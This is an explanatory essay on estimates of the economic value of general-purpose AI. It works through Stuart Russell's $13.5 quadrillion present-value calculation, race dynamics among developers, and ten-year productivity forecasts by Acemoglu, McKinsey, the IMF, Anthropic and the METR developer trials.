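# The economic value of general-purpose AI and the race to build it

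## What do people mean by the economic value of general-purpose AI?

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can quickly learn to do well any task that people, or groups of people, can do well. Its economic value is the extra output, income or welfare that people expect it to bring. Some analysts put the gain in the quadrillions of dollars (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion), while some economists expect AI to add about one percent to output over ten years. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about what the technology will do, and partly because they measure different things. The first is a lump sum for a finished technology that does not yet exist, while the second is the change in yearly output from AI over a single decade.

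The figures matter outside economics because people often cite the size of the gain to explain why companies and governments are spending heavily to build the most capable systems, and why they would find it hard to slow down.

### A general system and a set of narrow tools

The definition above comes from *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a well-known AI textbook. "Quickly learn" means nobody has to build a new system for each job. "Groups of people" means the standard is what a hospital or a construction firm can do, which is much more than any one person can.

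A narrow tool does one kind of work. In Russell's example, a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, and the reverse is true of a chess program. Such uneven abilities cannot be measured on one scale of intelligence, so Russell does not expect a single moment when AI overtakes people. By the time a system could do everything people do, it would already be far ahead of them in many areas, because computers are much faster and can take in and store much more.

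An AI tool that does one task can save at most what that task costs. Suppose drawings and permits make up a tenth of the cost of a house. A program that does that work for nothing cuts the cost of the house by a tenth, however good the program is, because the bricklayers and electricians still have to be paid. More such tools would help in the same limited way, and somebody would still have to coordinate them. General-purpose AI could in principle take on the whole job. Russell imagines systems that all have access to the whole of human knowledge and skill and differ only in their bodies, with legged robots for construction, wheeled ones for haulage and quadcopters for aerial inspection. A project would then no longer need layers of contractors and subcontractors. "Politics and economics aside", he writes, anyone could call on an organisation of software and robots to build a bridge or cook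 dinner for a hundred guests.

That picture includes a lot of physical work. A system that did every office job superbly but could not lay bricks would not meet the definition, and its value would probably fall short of the largest estimates too.

In spring 2022, Russell thought general-purpose AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs. AI has advanced so much since then that this forecast needs fresh evidence. His definition is less dated because it does not depend on when the technology arrives.

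### GDP, income per person and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services that a country, or the world, produces in a year. Only final goods are included, to avoid double counting. A loaf sold to a shopper counts, but the flour the baker used does not, because the price of the loaf already covers it.

The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, puts world GDP at $118.2 trillion in 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports that the fund's October forecast for 2026 is slightly higher, at just over $128 trillion.

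The increase from $118.2 trillion to $126.3 trillion is almost 7 percent, but much of that comes from higher prices and shifts in exchange rates. Real growth, which excludes both, is only 2.6 percent in the same April tables. The totals also convert every currency at market exchange rates, although a dollar buys far more haircuts in Delhi than in New York. Purchasing power parity corrects for this by valuing the same goods at the same price everywhere, and on that basis the IMF projects world output of $222.8 trillion for 2026. Both totals are valid, but an estimate of AI's value that starts from the second will be about three quarters larger than one that starts from the first, even if the assumptions about AI are the same.

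Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) cites the IMF's October forecast of 3.1 percent growth for 2026, a useful yardstick for ordinary growth. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about 23 years and grows tenfold in about 75.

GDP per person is total GDP divided by population. With a little over 8 billion people, the world average is between $15,000 and $16,000 a year, but countries vary widely. The Indian Express' *Top 10 largest economies in the world in 2026* (2026) lists 2026 figures of $94,430 for the United States, $14,874 for China and $2,813 for India. Adjusting for purchasing power parity narrows these gaps but doesn't close them. Because GDP per person is an average, it can rise while most people's incomes stay the same. It also leaves out things that have no price, such as unpaid care at home and extra years of life,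 and a good share of what people hope for from AI has no price.

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labour and capital combined. A bakery with two bakers and one oven makes 200 loaves a day. If the owner hires a third baker and buys a second oven, output goes up because the inputs went up. If the two bakers instead find a better way to work and get 220 loaves from the same oven and hours, TFP has risen by 10 percent.

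Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists work out how much growth the extra labour and capital account for and call the rest TFP:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers, very roughly one third and two thirds. If output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and labour by 1 percent, capital accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of that output growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves TFP growth of 1 percent.

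Forecasters of AI's effects often estimate gains in TFP, which readers often mistake for gains in GDP. The GDP gain is usually larger because higher TFP makes new machines and buildings earn more, so firms install more of them, which raises output further. In the standard growth model, with the shares above, a lasting 1 percent gain in TFP eventually raises output by about 1.5 percent.

### Present value

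A technology that raises income does so year after year. Economists express this stream of future income as a single number, its present value, which is what the stream is worth today when later income counts for less. The discount rate is the percentage by which income counts for less with each year of delay. At 5 percent, $100 due in a year is worth about $95 now, because $95 in an account that pays 5 percent grows to about $100 in a year. By the same reasoning, $100 due in 20 years is worth about $38 now, and $100 due in 50 years about $9.

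For a payment of $100 every year forever, these shrinking amounts add up to a finite total of 100 / 0.05 = $2,000. This makes sense because $2,000 in an account at 5 percent interest pays out $100 a year without running down. The total depends heavily on the rate.

| Discount rate | $100 a year for ever, worth today | The same, if payments start ten years later | Years that supply half of the $100-a-year value |
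|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3,333 | $2,480 | 23 |
| 5% | $2,000 | $1,228 | 14 |
| 7% | $1,429 | $726 | 10 |

Lowering the discount rate from 7 percent to 3 percent more than doubles the value of the same stream of money. Delay reduces the value more at a higher rate, so waiting ten years removes about a quarter of it at 3 percent and half at 7 percent. If the payments grow, the formula divides by the discount rate minus the growth rate, which makes the value even more sensitive to the discount rate. A payment that starts at $100 and grows by 2 percent a year is worth $3,333 at a 5 percent discount rate and $10,000 at 3 percent.

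For a company, the right discount rate is roughly the return its investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. The world as a whole has no such investors, so its rate is partly a moral choice about how much a gain to people in 2080 should count compared with a gain to people now. Economists have argued about this for decades without settling it, so the rate is the first thing to check in any present-value estimate.

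A present value is a lump sum, while GDP is a yearly flow, so comparing a present value in the quadrillions of dollars with a world GDP of $128 trillion is like comparing the price of a house with a year's rent.

### Who gets the gain

Suppose an accountant charges a household $500 to prepare its taxes, and an AI company starts doing the same job for $20, of which $15 goes on computing power and other costs. The household saves $480, and the company earns $20 in revenue and $5 in profit. If the accountant moves on to other work worth just as much, the world gains $485, because a job that took $500 of skilled labour now takes $15 of resources. The company's capture share, the fraction of the total benefit the developer keeps as profit, is 5/485, or about 1 percent.

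The world gains $485 whatever the price, but the price determines how much of that gain the company keeps. A company with no serious rival might charge $400, make $385 of profit and keep 79 percent of the gain. A company with several good rivals might have to charge $16, make $1 of profit and keep 0.2 percent. Revenue is a poor guide to both the world's gain and the company's profit. It is far below the world's gain when competition is fierce, and it can be large at a company that makes no profit.

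The world's gain also depends on the accountant finding other work. If that never happens, the household saves only what the accountant loses, and the world has gained little except the accountant's free time. Estimates of the world's gain nearly always assume that people and resources move on to something useful.

The gain to the world, revenue and profit can differ enormously in size. Russell in 2022 put the present value of general-purpose AI to the world at $13.5 quadrillion, at a discount rate of 5 percent. In September 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, expected to take in about $3.7 billion that year and lose about $5 billion, according to press reports of its financial documents. AI companies have grown a great deal since 2024, but these figures still illustrate the difference.

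Spending on AI is a fourth quantity, and people easily mistake it for a benefit. According to Business Standard, the IMF expected strong investment in AI to offset much of the damage to world growth in 2026 from war and expensive oil, and it raised its forecasts for countries that supply the hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. Building a data centre adds to that year's GDP whether or not anyone ever uses it for anything valuable. The IMF therefore included among its risks a reassessment of AI's profitability that would sharply reduce investment and asset prices.

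The value a state can keep is harder to put in dollars, because much of it is relative. According to Voronoi, the American economy is $32.64 trillion and the Chinese economy $21.55 trillion in the October forecasts, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. A technology that raised both by half would make more than 1.7 billion people richer and leave that ratio unchanged. A government that cared only about its relative position would see no advantage in it, but might pay a great deal for a military lead that added nothing to world output.

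The prize is what a company or state expects to gain by being first or ahead, as distinct from what the world gains. It includes avoided losses, such as the customers an established firm would lose if a rival's system were clearly better. The prize can be modest even when the world gains a great deal, because competition can pass nearly all the benefit to users. Russell warns that corporations, elites or countries may try to keep the technology and its benefits to themselves. That would raise the prize for whoever succeeded and shrink the gain for everyone else.

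### Two claims about the value

Much of the argument over general-purpose AI rests on two claims that people tend to make together. The first is that the gain would be enormous, and the second is that the size of the gain drives a race to build the technology that is hard to slow. Russell moves from the first claim to the second within a few paragraphs, writing that the possible gains "tower over" current spending on research, that the incentives to continue are therefore huge, and that "the momentum appears unstoppable".

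The first claim is about the world's income, and economists can examine it with the tools above. The second is about how a small number of companies and governments behave, and it needs two further assumptions. One is that the prize grows along with the world's gain, which the tax example shows is not guaranteed. The other is that a bigger prize makes competitors move faster or take less care because each fears losing to the others, a pattern that researchers call race dynamics. A bigger prize might instead make them more careful with something so valuable, or more willing to strike a deal and share it.

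Capturing even a tiny share of the value could be enough to motivate a company to race, since one percent of a quadrillion dollars is $10 trillion. It is less clear whether a company would race harder for two percent than for one. Researchers use formal models of races to study questions like this.

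## How did Stuart Russell arrive at $13.5 quadrillion?

Russell's $13.5 quadrillion is the best-known figure behind the claim that general-purpose AI would bring an enormous economic gain. He first published the two-line calculation three years before the essay, in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers.

Russell starts by asking what it would be worth to raise everyone on Earth, sustainably, to a living standard that people in a rich country would call respectable. He defines "respectable" as the 88th percentile of US income, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. He estimates that this would raise world GDP from $76 trillion, roughly its level in the mid-2010s, to $750 trillion. That is about $100,000 for each of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive at that time, including children.

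The rest is the formula for a payment that continues for ever:

Extra output: $750 trillion − $76 trillion = $674 trillion a year

Present value at 5 percent: $674 trillion / 0.05 = $13,480 trillion, or about $13.5 quadrillion

In the book, Russell offers this figure "in very crude terms" for what human-level AI might be worth if it can deliver that living standard. He adds that these are "all made-up numbers" unless one has some idea of how AI could do it. The caution is fair, because Russell assumes the tenfold rise in output and converts it into a lump sum without estimating what AI can do.

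### Where the tenfold rise would come from

People on average can't consume more than they produce, so output per person has to go up. Russell's example is a fleet of driverless taxis. If ten people can manage a thousand vehicles, each produces a hundred times as much transport as a driver does. He expects the same in making the cars and mining the ore for them, and points to iron mines in northern Australia that already run almost without people on site.

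Each of those systems took a large engineering project of its own. General-purpose AI would remove that step, and Russell compares this to the change in travel. In slides for a talk, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, he estimates that a trip to Australia in 1800 cost a billion dollars, took ten years and would probably have killed the traveler, while the same trip in 2020 cost $1,000 and took a day. He then proposes applying that cost reduction to houses, hospitals, schools and the training of surgeons.

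The travel example is weak support for Russell's claim that the tenfold rise needs no further revolutionary technology, only better and wider use of what exists. Travel became cheap because people invented steamships and then jet aircraft. In the history Russell cites, GDP per person last rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010, an average of about 1.2 percent a year, and that rise required railways, electricity, cars, telephones and computers.

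The gap between countries is better evidence for Russell's estimate. With existing technology, the average American produces about six times as much as the average person in the world. Most of the difference comes from equipment, skills, organisation and government, so raising the world to American levels of output would require more equipment and materials but no new physics. Russell told the US Senate in his 2023 *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that AI cannot create more land or raw materials, and that competition for both would increase as societies became richer.

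### The same sum with today's GDP

World GDP is now about $128 trillion, and there are two simple ways to update the estimate. If the target stays at $750 trillion, the extra output is $622 trillion a year, worth $12.4 quadrillion at a 5 percent discount rate. If the target instead stays at the same multiple of current GDP, a little under ten, it rises to about $1,260 trillion, raising the present value to $22.7 quadrillion.

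The first is too low, because prices, American incomes and the world's population have all risen since Russell chose his target. The second is nearer to what he meant, though part of the increase is only inflation.

A third version is easier to picture and to check. If everyone's output rose at once and permanently to that of the average American today, world GDP would be around $780 trillion, and the gain would be worth about $13 quadrillion, close to the headline figure.

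### Discount rate and speed

Russell uses a discount rate of 5 percent in both the book and the essay. At 3 percent, his $674 trillion a year would be worth $22.5 quadrillion, and at 7 percent it would be worth $9.6 quadrillion.

The speed of the phase-in matters about as much. Russell gives $9.4 quadrillion if the technology is phased in over ten years and $6.8 quadrillion over twenty. He doesn't describe the path output would follow, but we can try a few and see which comes close to his figures. The totals below are in quadrillions of dollars and use a 5 percent discount rate, applied continuously.

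| How output gets from $76 trillion to $750 trillion | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's figures | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| Same percentage growth every year | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| Same number of dollars added every year | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| No change until the end, then all at once | 8.2 | 5.0 |

Assuming constant percentage growth gives values within 5 percent of his figures in both cases, so he probably used something like it. It gives a lower value than straight-line growth because most of the increase in output comes late. Halfway through a ten-year phase-in, output would be about $240 trillion with constant percentage growth and $413 trillion with straight-line growth.

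The world economy would have to grow about 26 percent a year to go from $76 trillion to $750 trillion in ten years, or 12 percent a year to do so in twenty. The IMF forecast growth of 3.1 percent for 2026, so even Russell's slower case requires about four times that rate for two decades.

The discount rate and the phase-in also compound. With constant percentage growth, the totals in quadrillions of dollars are:

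| Discount rate | At once | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22.5 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| 5% | 13.5 | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| 7% | 9.6 | 6.1 | 4.0 |

The nine values in this table all describe the same technology, yet the largest is more than five times the smallest. Even $4 quadrillion is about thirty years of the world's current output, so any of the nine would support the claim that the technology is worth far more than anyone is spending on AI.

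### What the sum takes for granted

Russell's estimate assumes that world output would stay at $76 trillion a year forever without general-purpose AI. Ordinary growth has already taken output well past that. If output grew from $76 trillion at 3 percent a year, it would reach $750 trillion without general-purpose AI in about 77 years, and AI would add nothing after that. Counting only the difference between $750 trillion and this growing output until then reduces the $13.5 quadrillion to a little under $12 quadrillion.

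That correction assumes the world with AI stops growing once it reaches $750 trillion, which is also odd. If both worlds grew at 3 percent and the one with AI stayed ten times richer, the gain would also grow at 3 percent, and its present value would be $674 trillion / (0.05 − 0.03), or $33.7 quadrillion. I see no good reason to prefer either assumption as a general rule, and the difference between their results is larger than any difference made by choosing a discount rate of 5 or 7 percent.

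The assumption that the gain lasts forever matters much less. At a 5 percent discount rate, a gain that stopped after 50 years would still be worth $12.3 quadrillion.

The calculation also counts every extra dollar equally, whoever receives it, although an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Russell describes a world where everyone reaches the same comfortable income, but the present value would be the same if a few people received the whole $674 trillion a year.

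### The odds and the bill

The $13.5 quadrillion is the value if success is certain. If it isn't, the simplest correction is to multiply by the probability of success. A 10 percent chance would be worth about $1.35 quadrillion, and a 1 percent chance about $135 trillion, a little more than one year of world output. This assumes that the world would carry on as before after a failure. Russell told the Senate that failure could be far worse, up to human extinction, and such a loss has to be subtracted separately.

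Subtracting what companies spend on AI research barely changes the total. In a December interview, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), Russell put the coming year's budget for building general-purpose AI at a trillion dollars, about 50 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. A trillion dollars is 1/13,500 of his estimate. By his figures, the world would gain more than it spent if that trillion raised the chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point.

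Research is the smaller part of the cost, however. A world that produces ten times as much needs many more power stations, factories, robots, houses and roads. Rich economies typically hold capital worth around three times their yearly output. At that ratio, an extra $674 trillion a year requires about $2 quadrillion of new capital. If 4 percent of that capital wears out each year, replacing it forever costs another $1.6 quadrillion in present value. Subtracting both costs reduces the $13.5 quadrillion to about $9.8 quadrillion.

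AI might make capital cheaper, since robots could build more robots, so the actual cost could be less than $2 quadrillion. But $2 quadrillion is nearly sixteen years of current world output, which rules out the immediate jump assumed in the $13.5 quadrillion figure. The phased-in totals of $9.4 and $6.8 quadrillion are better to quote, though they also leave out the cost of the capital.

### From $13.5 quadrillion to $15 quadrillion

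Russell has since given larger figures with fewer caveats. He told the Senate "about 14 quadrillion dollars" in 2023, which is the old number rounded up. In *AI*, a July 2024 talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) called 15 quadrillion dollars the "minimum cash value" of the technology and said the real value was probably far higher. He repeated the $15 quadrillion as his own estimate in the 2025 interview. He gave no new calculation either time. He may have divided the full $750 trillion by 0.05 without first subtracting what the world already produces, which gives exactly $15 quadrillion, or he may have rounded again or allowed for inflation.

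Calling the 2019 sum a "minimum" is hard to defend, because a higher discount rate, a slower phase-in, the cost of capital and any doubt about success would all lower the total. Russell can fairly say that the sum leaves out some large benefits. In his testimony he lists better healthcare, teaching fitted to each child and faster science, none of which the $674 trillion includes.

### The magnet

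Russell uses the number mainly to explain why companies and countries invest so much in AI. In 2019, when they were investing tens of billions of dollars a year, he called those sums "minuscule compared to the size of the prize". In 2023 he called them "just a rounding error". In 2024 he said a trillion-dollar data centre "sounds like a lot of money, but it's not". Spending rose more than tenfold over those years, but the comparison still held because the prize he estimates is so much larger.

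From there he argues that the work will be very hard to stop. The essay describes momentum that "appears unstoppable", and in his testimony Russell describes a "gigantic magnet in the future" that pulls harder the closer people get. In the interview, he explained that as the goal gets nearer, success becomes more likely, so people are more willing to invest. The work also produces useful things along the way, such as ChatGPT, which bring in revenue.

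Progress toward general-purpose AI raises its present value by making success seem likelier and sooner. Suppose investors see a 50 percent chance of success in 30 years. At a 5 percent discount rate, the prospect is worth about $1.6 quadrillion today. If progress convinces them that the chance is 80 percent and the wait only 10 years, it is worth $6.6 quadrillion, about four times as much, although the estimated value of success is still $13.5 quadrillion. So when spending produces visible progress, investors have reason to spend more.

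This explains why investment would rise, but it is a weaker reason to think that nobody could stop. Investors would receive only part of the $13.5 quadrillion, while the world as a whole, which would receive all of it, also has the most to lose if the technology goes wrong.

Russell hardly mentions the quadrillions when he explains why particular companies keep going. He told the interviewer that a chief executive who decided to stop would be replaced, because investors have put their money in to get the technology built. If a company seemed to be falling behind, its funding would quickly move elsewhere. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, a report on the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, quotes testimony about similar worries at Google DeepMind, that they were in a race "they couldn't pull out of". This pressure depends on what rivals are doing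 and on investors expecting a good return, so it would be much the same if the world's gain were a tenth of Russell's estimate.

Russell also does not treat the outcome as settled. In the interview he said that humanity might refrain from building the technology, though he thought this would be "extraordinarily difficult". Asked whether he would press a button that stopped all progress in AI, he answered "Not yet", because he still saw a decent chance of making it safe. He advised the Senate that regulators should take systems off the market when they break basic safety rules, a measure that would be pointless if the momentum were unstoppable.

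## Why do ten-year forecasts of AI's effect on output differ so widely?

Russell assumed a tenfold rise in output and calculated what it would be worth. Economists who forecast ten years ahead instead start with the tasks AI can already do, estimate how much cheaper it makes them, and add up the savings. Their forecasts of the extra output after a decade range from about 1 percent to about 20 percent. They mostly do the same calculation, and differences in their inputs explain most of the range.

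### The multiplication

Forecasters usually use a task-based model, which treats the economy as a set of tasks and calculates AI's effect from which tasks it does and how much cheaper it makes them. The best-known example, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

The rule for adding up tasks is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one part of an economy becomes a little more efficient, TFP for the whole economy rises by that gain times the part's share of GDP. Suppose a country spends 2 percent of its GDP on translation, and new software makes translation 10 percent cheaper. The country can produce everything it did before with 0.2 percent of its resources left over. Economists don't have to trace how cheaper translation affects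 law firms or film studios, because the price those firms were already paying reflects what translation was worth to them.

The rule is exact only for small changes. If translation became almost free, the gain would depend on how much more of it people wanted. If they wanted no more than before, they would save at most the 2 percent they used to spend on it.

Acemoglu applies the rule in a few steps.

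| Step | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks, weighted by value, that AI can affect | 19.9% | Ratings of job tasks by people and by GPT-4 |
| Share of those where using AI pays within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Tasks that AI actually changes | 4.6% | 19.9% × 23% |
| Labour cost saved on each | 27% | Average of two studies of AI at work |
| Total cost saved on each | 14.4% | 27% × labour's share of the cost, a little over half |
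| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 4.6% × 14.4% |

The first step weights tasks by value, so a task that occupies many well-paid people counts for more than one that occupies a few. The labour share matters because AI that saves a clerk's time doesn't reduce the rent on the clerk's office.

A gain of 0.66 percent over ten years is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu expects a somewhat larger rise in GDP, roughly 1 to 1.5 percent over the decade.

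The inputs are multiplied together, so moderate disagreements about each one produce a large disagreement about the result. Doubling the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of those where using it is profitable, and the cost saving on each task would raise the forecast from 0.66 to 5.3 percent. The doubled inputs would be about 40, 46 and 29 percent, none of which looks extreme.

### Hard tasks

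Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the studies behind the 27 percent saving looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn, where it is clear what to do and whether it worked. Diagnosing a lingering cough is harder, because the right answer depends on details of the case and often nobody finds out whether the diagnosis was right. Without reliable outcomes to learn from, a model can copy what doctors usually do but will struggle to do better.

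This argument lowers the forecast to less than 0.53 percent. The multiplication gives about that figure if a quarter of the affected work is hard in this sense and AI saves a quarter as much on it as on the rest.

AI's record since then partly supports the distinction. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, as an example of AI speeding up research. Mathematicians can check a proof, and programmers can run code to see if it works. But much valuable work, especially software, can be checked, so the distinction alone doesn't show that the total gain will be small.

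### What the critics would change

The 23 percent figure is the most outdated of the inputs. It comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), a study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, which is software that interprets images. The study compared the wages a firm would save with the cost of a vision system built for its own task, and found that for most tasks the savings would not justify the cost. A firm that rents a general model by the month avoids much of that cost. General models are also getting cheaper to run, and Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make them three times more efficient each year.

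Replacing 23 percent with 80 percent would raise the forecast to 2.3 percent, and assuming that AI is profitable everywhere it could be used would raise it to 2.9 percent. The 23 percent figure is probably too low, but correcting it wouldn't bring the forecast close to the highest ones unless AI could also do more tasks or save more on each.

The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more broadly that the calculation claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones, mainly its effect on research. The essay argues that productivity growth could double if more fields could make discoveries with large amounts of computing. The calculation can't include this, because it counts only savings on things the economy already does. Acemoglu accepts that AI may change science but doubts that the effect on output will be large within ten years. That is a reasonable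 guess, since a new drug or material usually takes years to reach the market. But it is a guess about timing, so a ten-year forecast is little evidence of whether AI could eventually make economies grow many times faster.

Company surveys also cast doubt on counting only cost savings. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at typical American firms, conducted by researchers including economists at the Atlanta and Richmond Federal Reserve banks. The gains the executives described appeared to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. If that holds up, a method based on cost savings misses much of what firms gain from AI.

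Some omissions lead forecasts to overstate AI's benefits. Acemoglu points out that AI will also create tasks that make people worse off, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. GDP counts what companies earn from such work like any other output.

### The older headline forecasts

Earlier forecasts that made the news were much larger than Acemoglu's. The consultancy PwC forecast in *Sizing the prize* (2017) that AI could make world GDP up to 14 percent higher in 2030, a gain of $15.7 trillion. Of that, $6.6 trillion would come from higher productivity. The other $9.1 trillion would come from consumers buying more because AI would make products better, more varied and more personal, an effect that Acemoglu's calculation leaves out. PwC's forecast also predates modern chatbots and covers every kind of AI.

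Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs forecast in March 2023 that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could raise world GDP by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion. They expected it to raise annual US productivity growth by almost 1.5 percentage points for ten years. They estimated that AI could take over about a quarter of current American work tasks, whereas Acemoglu expects it to affect 4.6 percent. They also assumed that most displaced workers would find other jobs and add to output there. Their ten years begin only once adoption is widespread, while Acemoglu's begin immediately, so their forecast could be right even if AI had very little effect before 2030.

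McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) estimates that the technology could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion of value a year. It estimates the benefit of each of 63 business uses, including extra sales as well as lower costs. The total assumes that companies adopt those uses and doesn't predict when they will. When McKinsey allowed for the speed of adoption, it expected generative AI to add only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth through 2040. The lower end of that range is close to Acemoglu's forecast, although people usually cite McKinsey and Acemoglu as opposites.

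### Newer forecasts on a common scale

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reran Acemoglu's formula with inputs from a wider reading of the same research. They estimated that AI would add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. The low end is Acemoglu's result, and the median is about ten times as large because the inputs differ. As a check, they estimated the gain if AI followed the pattern of electricity or 1990s computers, and got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. That comparison assumes that AI belongs with the most successful technologies in history.

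Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2025 that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, which have large finance and professional services sectors. They expected less in Italy and Japan, where more work is manual or is done in small firms.

The forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, is much closer to Acemoglu's. In September 2025 the group forecast that generative AI would raise American GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and by almost 3 percent by 2055. It estimated that AI could substantially affect about 40 percent of current GDP, twice Acemoglu's share, and assumed savings similar to his. The low result comes mainly from slow adoption. The boost to yearly growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in the early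 2030s and then fades, because firms gain from adopting a tool only once.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, produced one of the highest estimates in November 2025. Its researchers took 100,000 conversations with Claude and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI. The average estimate was about an hour and a half, and by this measure Claude cut the time by around 80 percent. They then applied Hulten's rule to those savings and, assuming that the whole economy adopts the tools over ten years, calculated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth.

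An 80 percent saving is three times the 27 percent in Acemoglu's calculation, and there are good reasons to think it is too high. People bring Claude the tasks it does well, and the estimate leaves out the time they spend checking and fixing the results after the conversation ends. The estimate also comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude. In January 2026 Anthropic lowered its forecast to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points to allow for tasks on which Claude fails, but that is still about ten times Acemoglu's forecast.

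In January 2026, the IMF estimated that AI would raise global growth by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year over the medium term, depending on how quickly countries adopt it and how well prepared they are.

The last column of the table expresses these results as extra output after ten years. It compounds yearly gains and, where the source gives TFP, multiplies by 1.5 to convert it to GDP.

| Forecast | Covers | Input that does most to set the result | Published result | Extra output after ten years |
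|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US | AI changes 4.6% of tasks | 0.66% more TFP in ten years | 1% |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | US | 40% of GDP affected, slow adoption | 1.5% more GDP by 2035 | 1.5% |
| McKinsey, 2023 | World | Speed of adoption | 0.1 to 0.6 points a year | 1 to 6% |
| IMF, 2026 | World | Speed of adoption | 0.1 to 0.8 points a year | 1 to 8% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | World | AI does a large share of work | 7% more GDP after wide adoption | 7% |
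| OECD, 2025 | US and similar | Mix of industries, adoption | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | 4 to 14% |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | US | Acemoglu's formula, higher inputs | 0.07 to 1.24 points of TFP a year | 1 to 20%, median 11% |
| PwC, 2017 | World | Consumers buy better products | Up to 14% more GDP by 2030 | Up to 14%, over 13 years |
| Anthropic, 2025 | US | 80% of time saved, full adoption | 1.8 points a year, later 1.0 to 1.2 | 20%, later 10 to 13% |

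All of these forecasts estimate the effect of using roughly the AI that existed when they were written, but more widely. None covers general-purpose AI in Russell's sense, which could also do the physical work. Even the highest forecast would take an economy only a small part of the way to a tenfold rise in output.

### Where the savings figures come from

The cost-savings estimates come from studies that compare people using an AI tool with people doing the same work without it. Acemoglu's 27 percent is the average of two such studies, so it depends on which studies he chose.

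In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents at a large software company. The company gave agents an assistant, built on an early OpenAI model, that suggested replies during chats with customers. Teams got the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Agents with the tool resolved about 14 percent more problems per hour. Novices and weaker agents improved by around a third, while the most experienced hardly improved, probably because the assistant had learned from the best agents' chats and passed on what they knew.

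In an online experiment published in *Science* in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as a press release or a short report, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and graders who didn't know who had used it rated their work 18 percent higher. The tasks took only about half an hour and needed no knowledge of a particular company, and chatbots help most with that kind of work.

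Acemoglu's forecast would be about 0.3 percent if it used only the customer support figure, and about 1 percent if it used only the writing figure. Neither figure comes from a random sample of the 4.6 percent of the economy to which the forecast applies it.

Software development has the most evidence, but the results conflict. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues analysed three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, covering almost 5,000 developers in total. Developers given an AI coding assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, though with a wide margin of error.

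METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found the opposite in July 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tasks had taken 19 percent longer with AI. The developers knew their projects well and had high standards, so they spent a lot of time reviewing and correcting what the AI wrote.

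METR began a larger follow-up the next month, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. AI cut task time by about 18 percent among developers who had also been in the original trial, and by about 4 percent among new recruits. In both groups the margin of error included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true speed-up was probably larger. As more people refuse to work without AI, trials of this kind become harder to run.

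The first METR trial is better evidence about how well people judge their own time savings. If skilled people can't tell whether a tool has made them faster or slower, surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them aren't very informative. Executives may have the same problem, because Baslandze and colleagues found that measured gains at firms lagged behind the gains their executives perceived.

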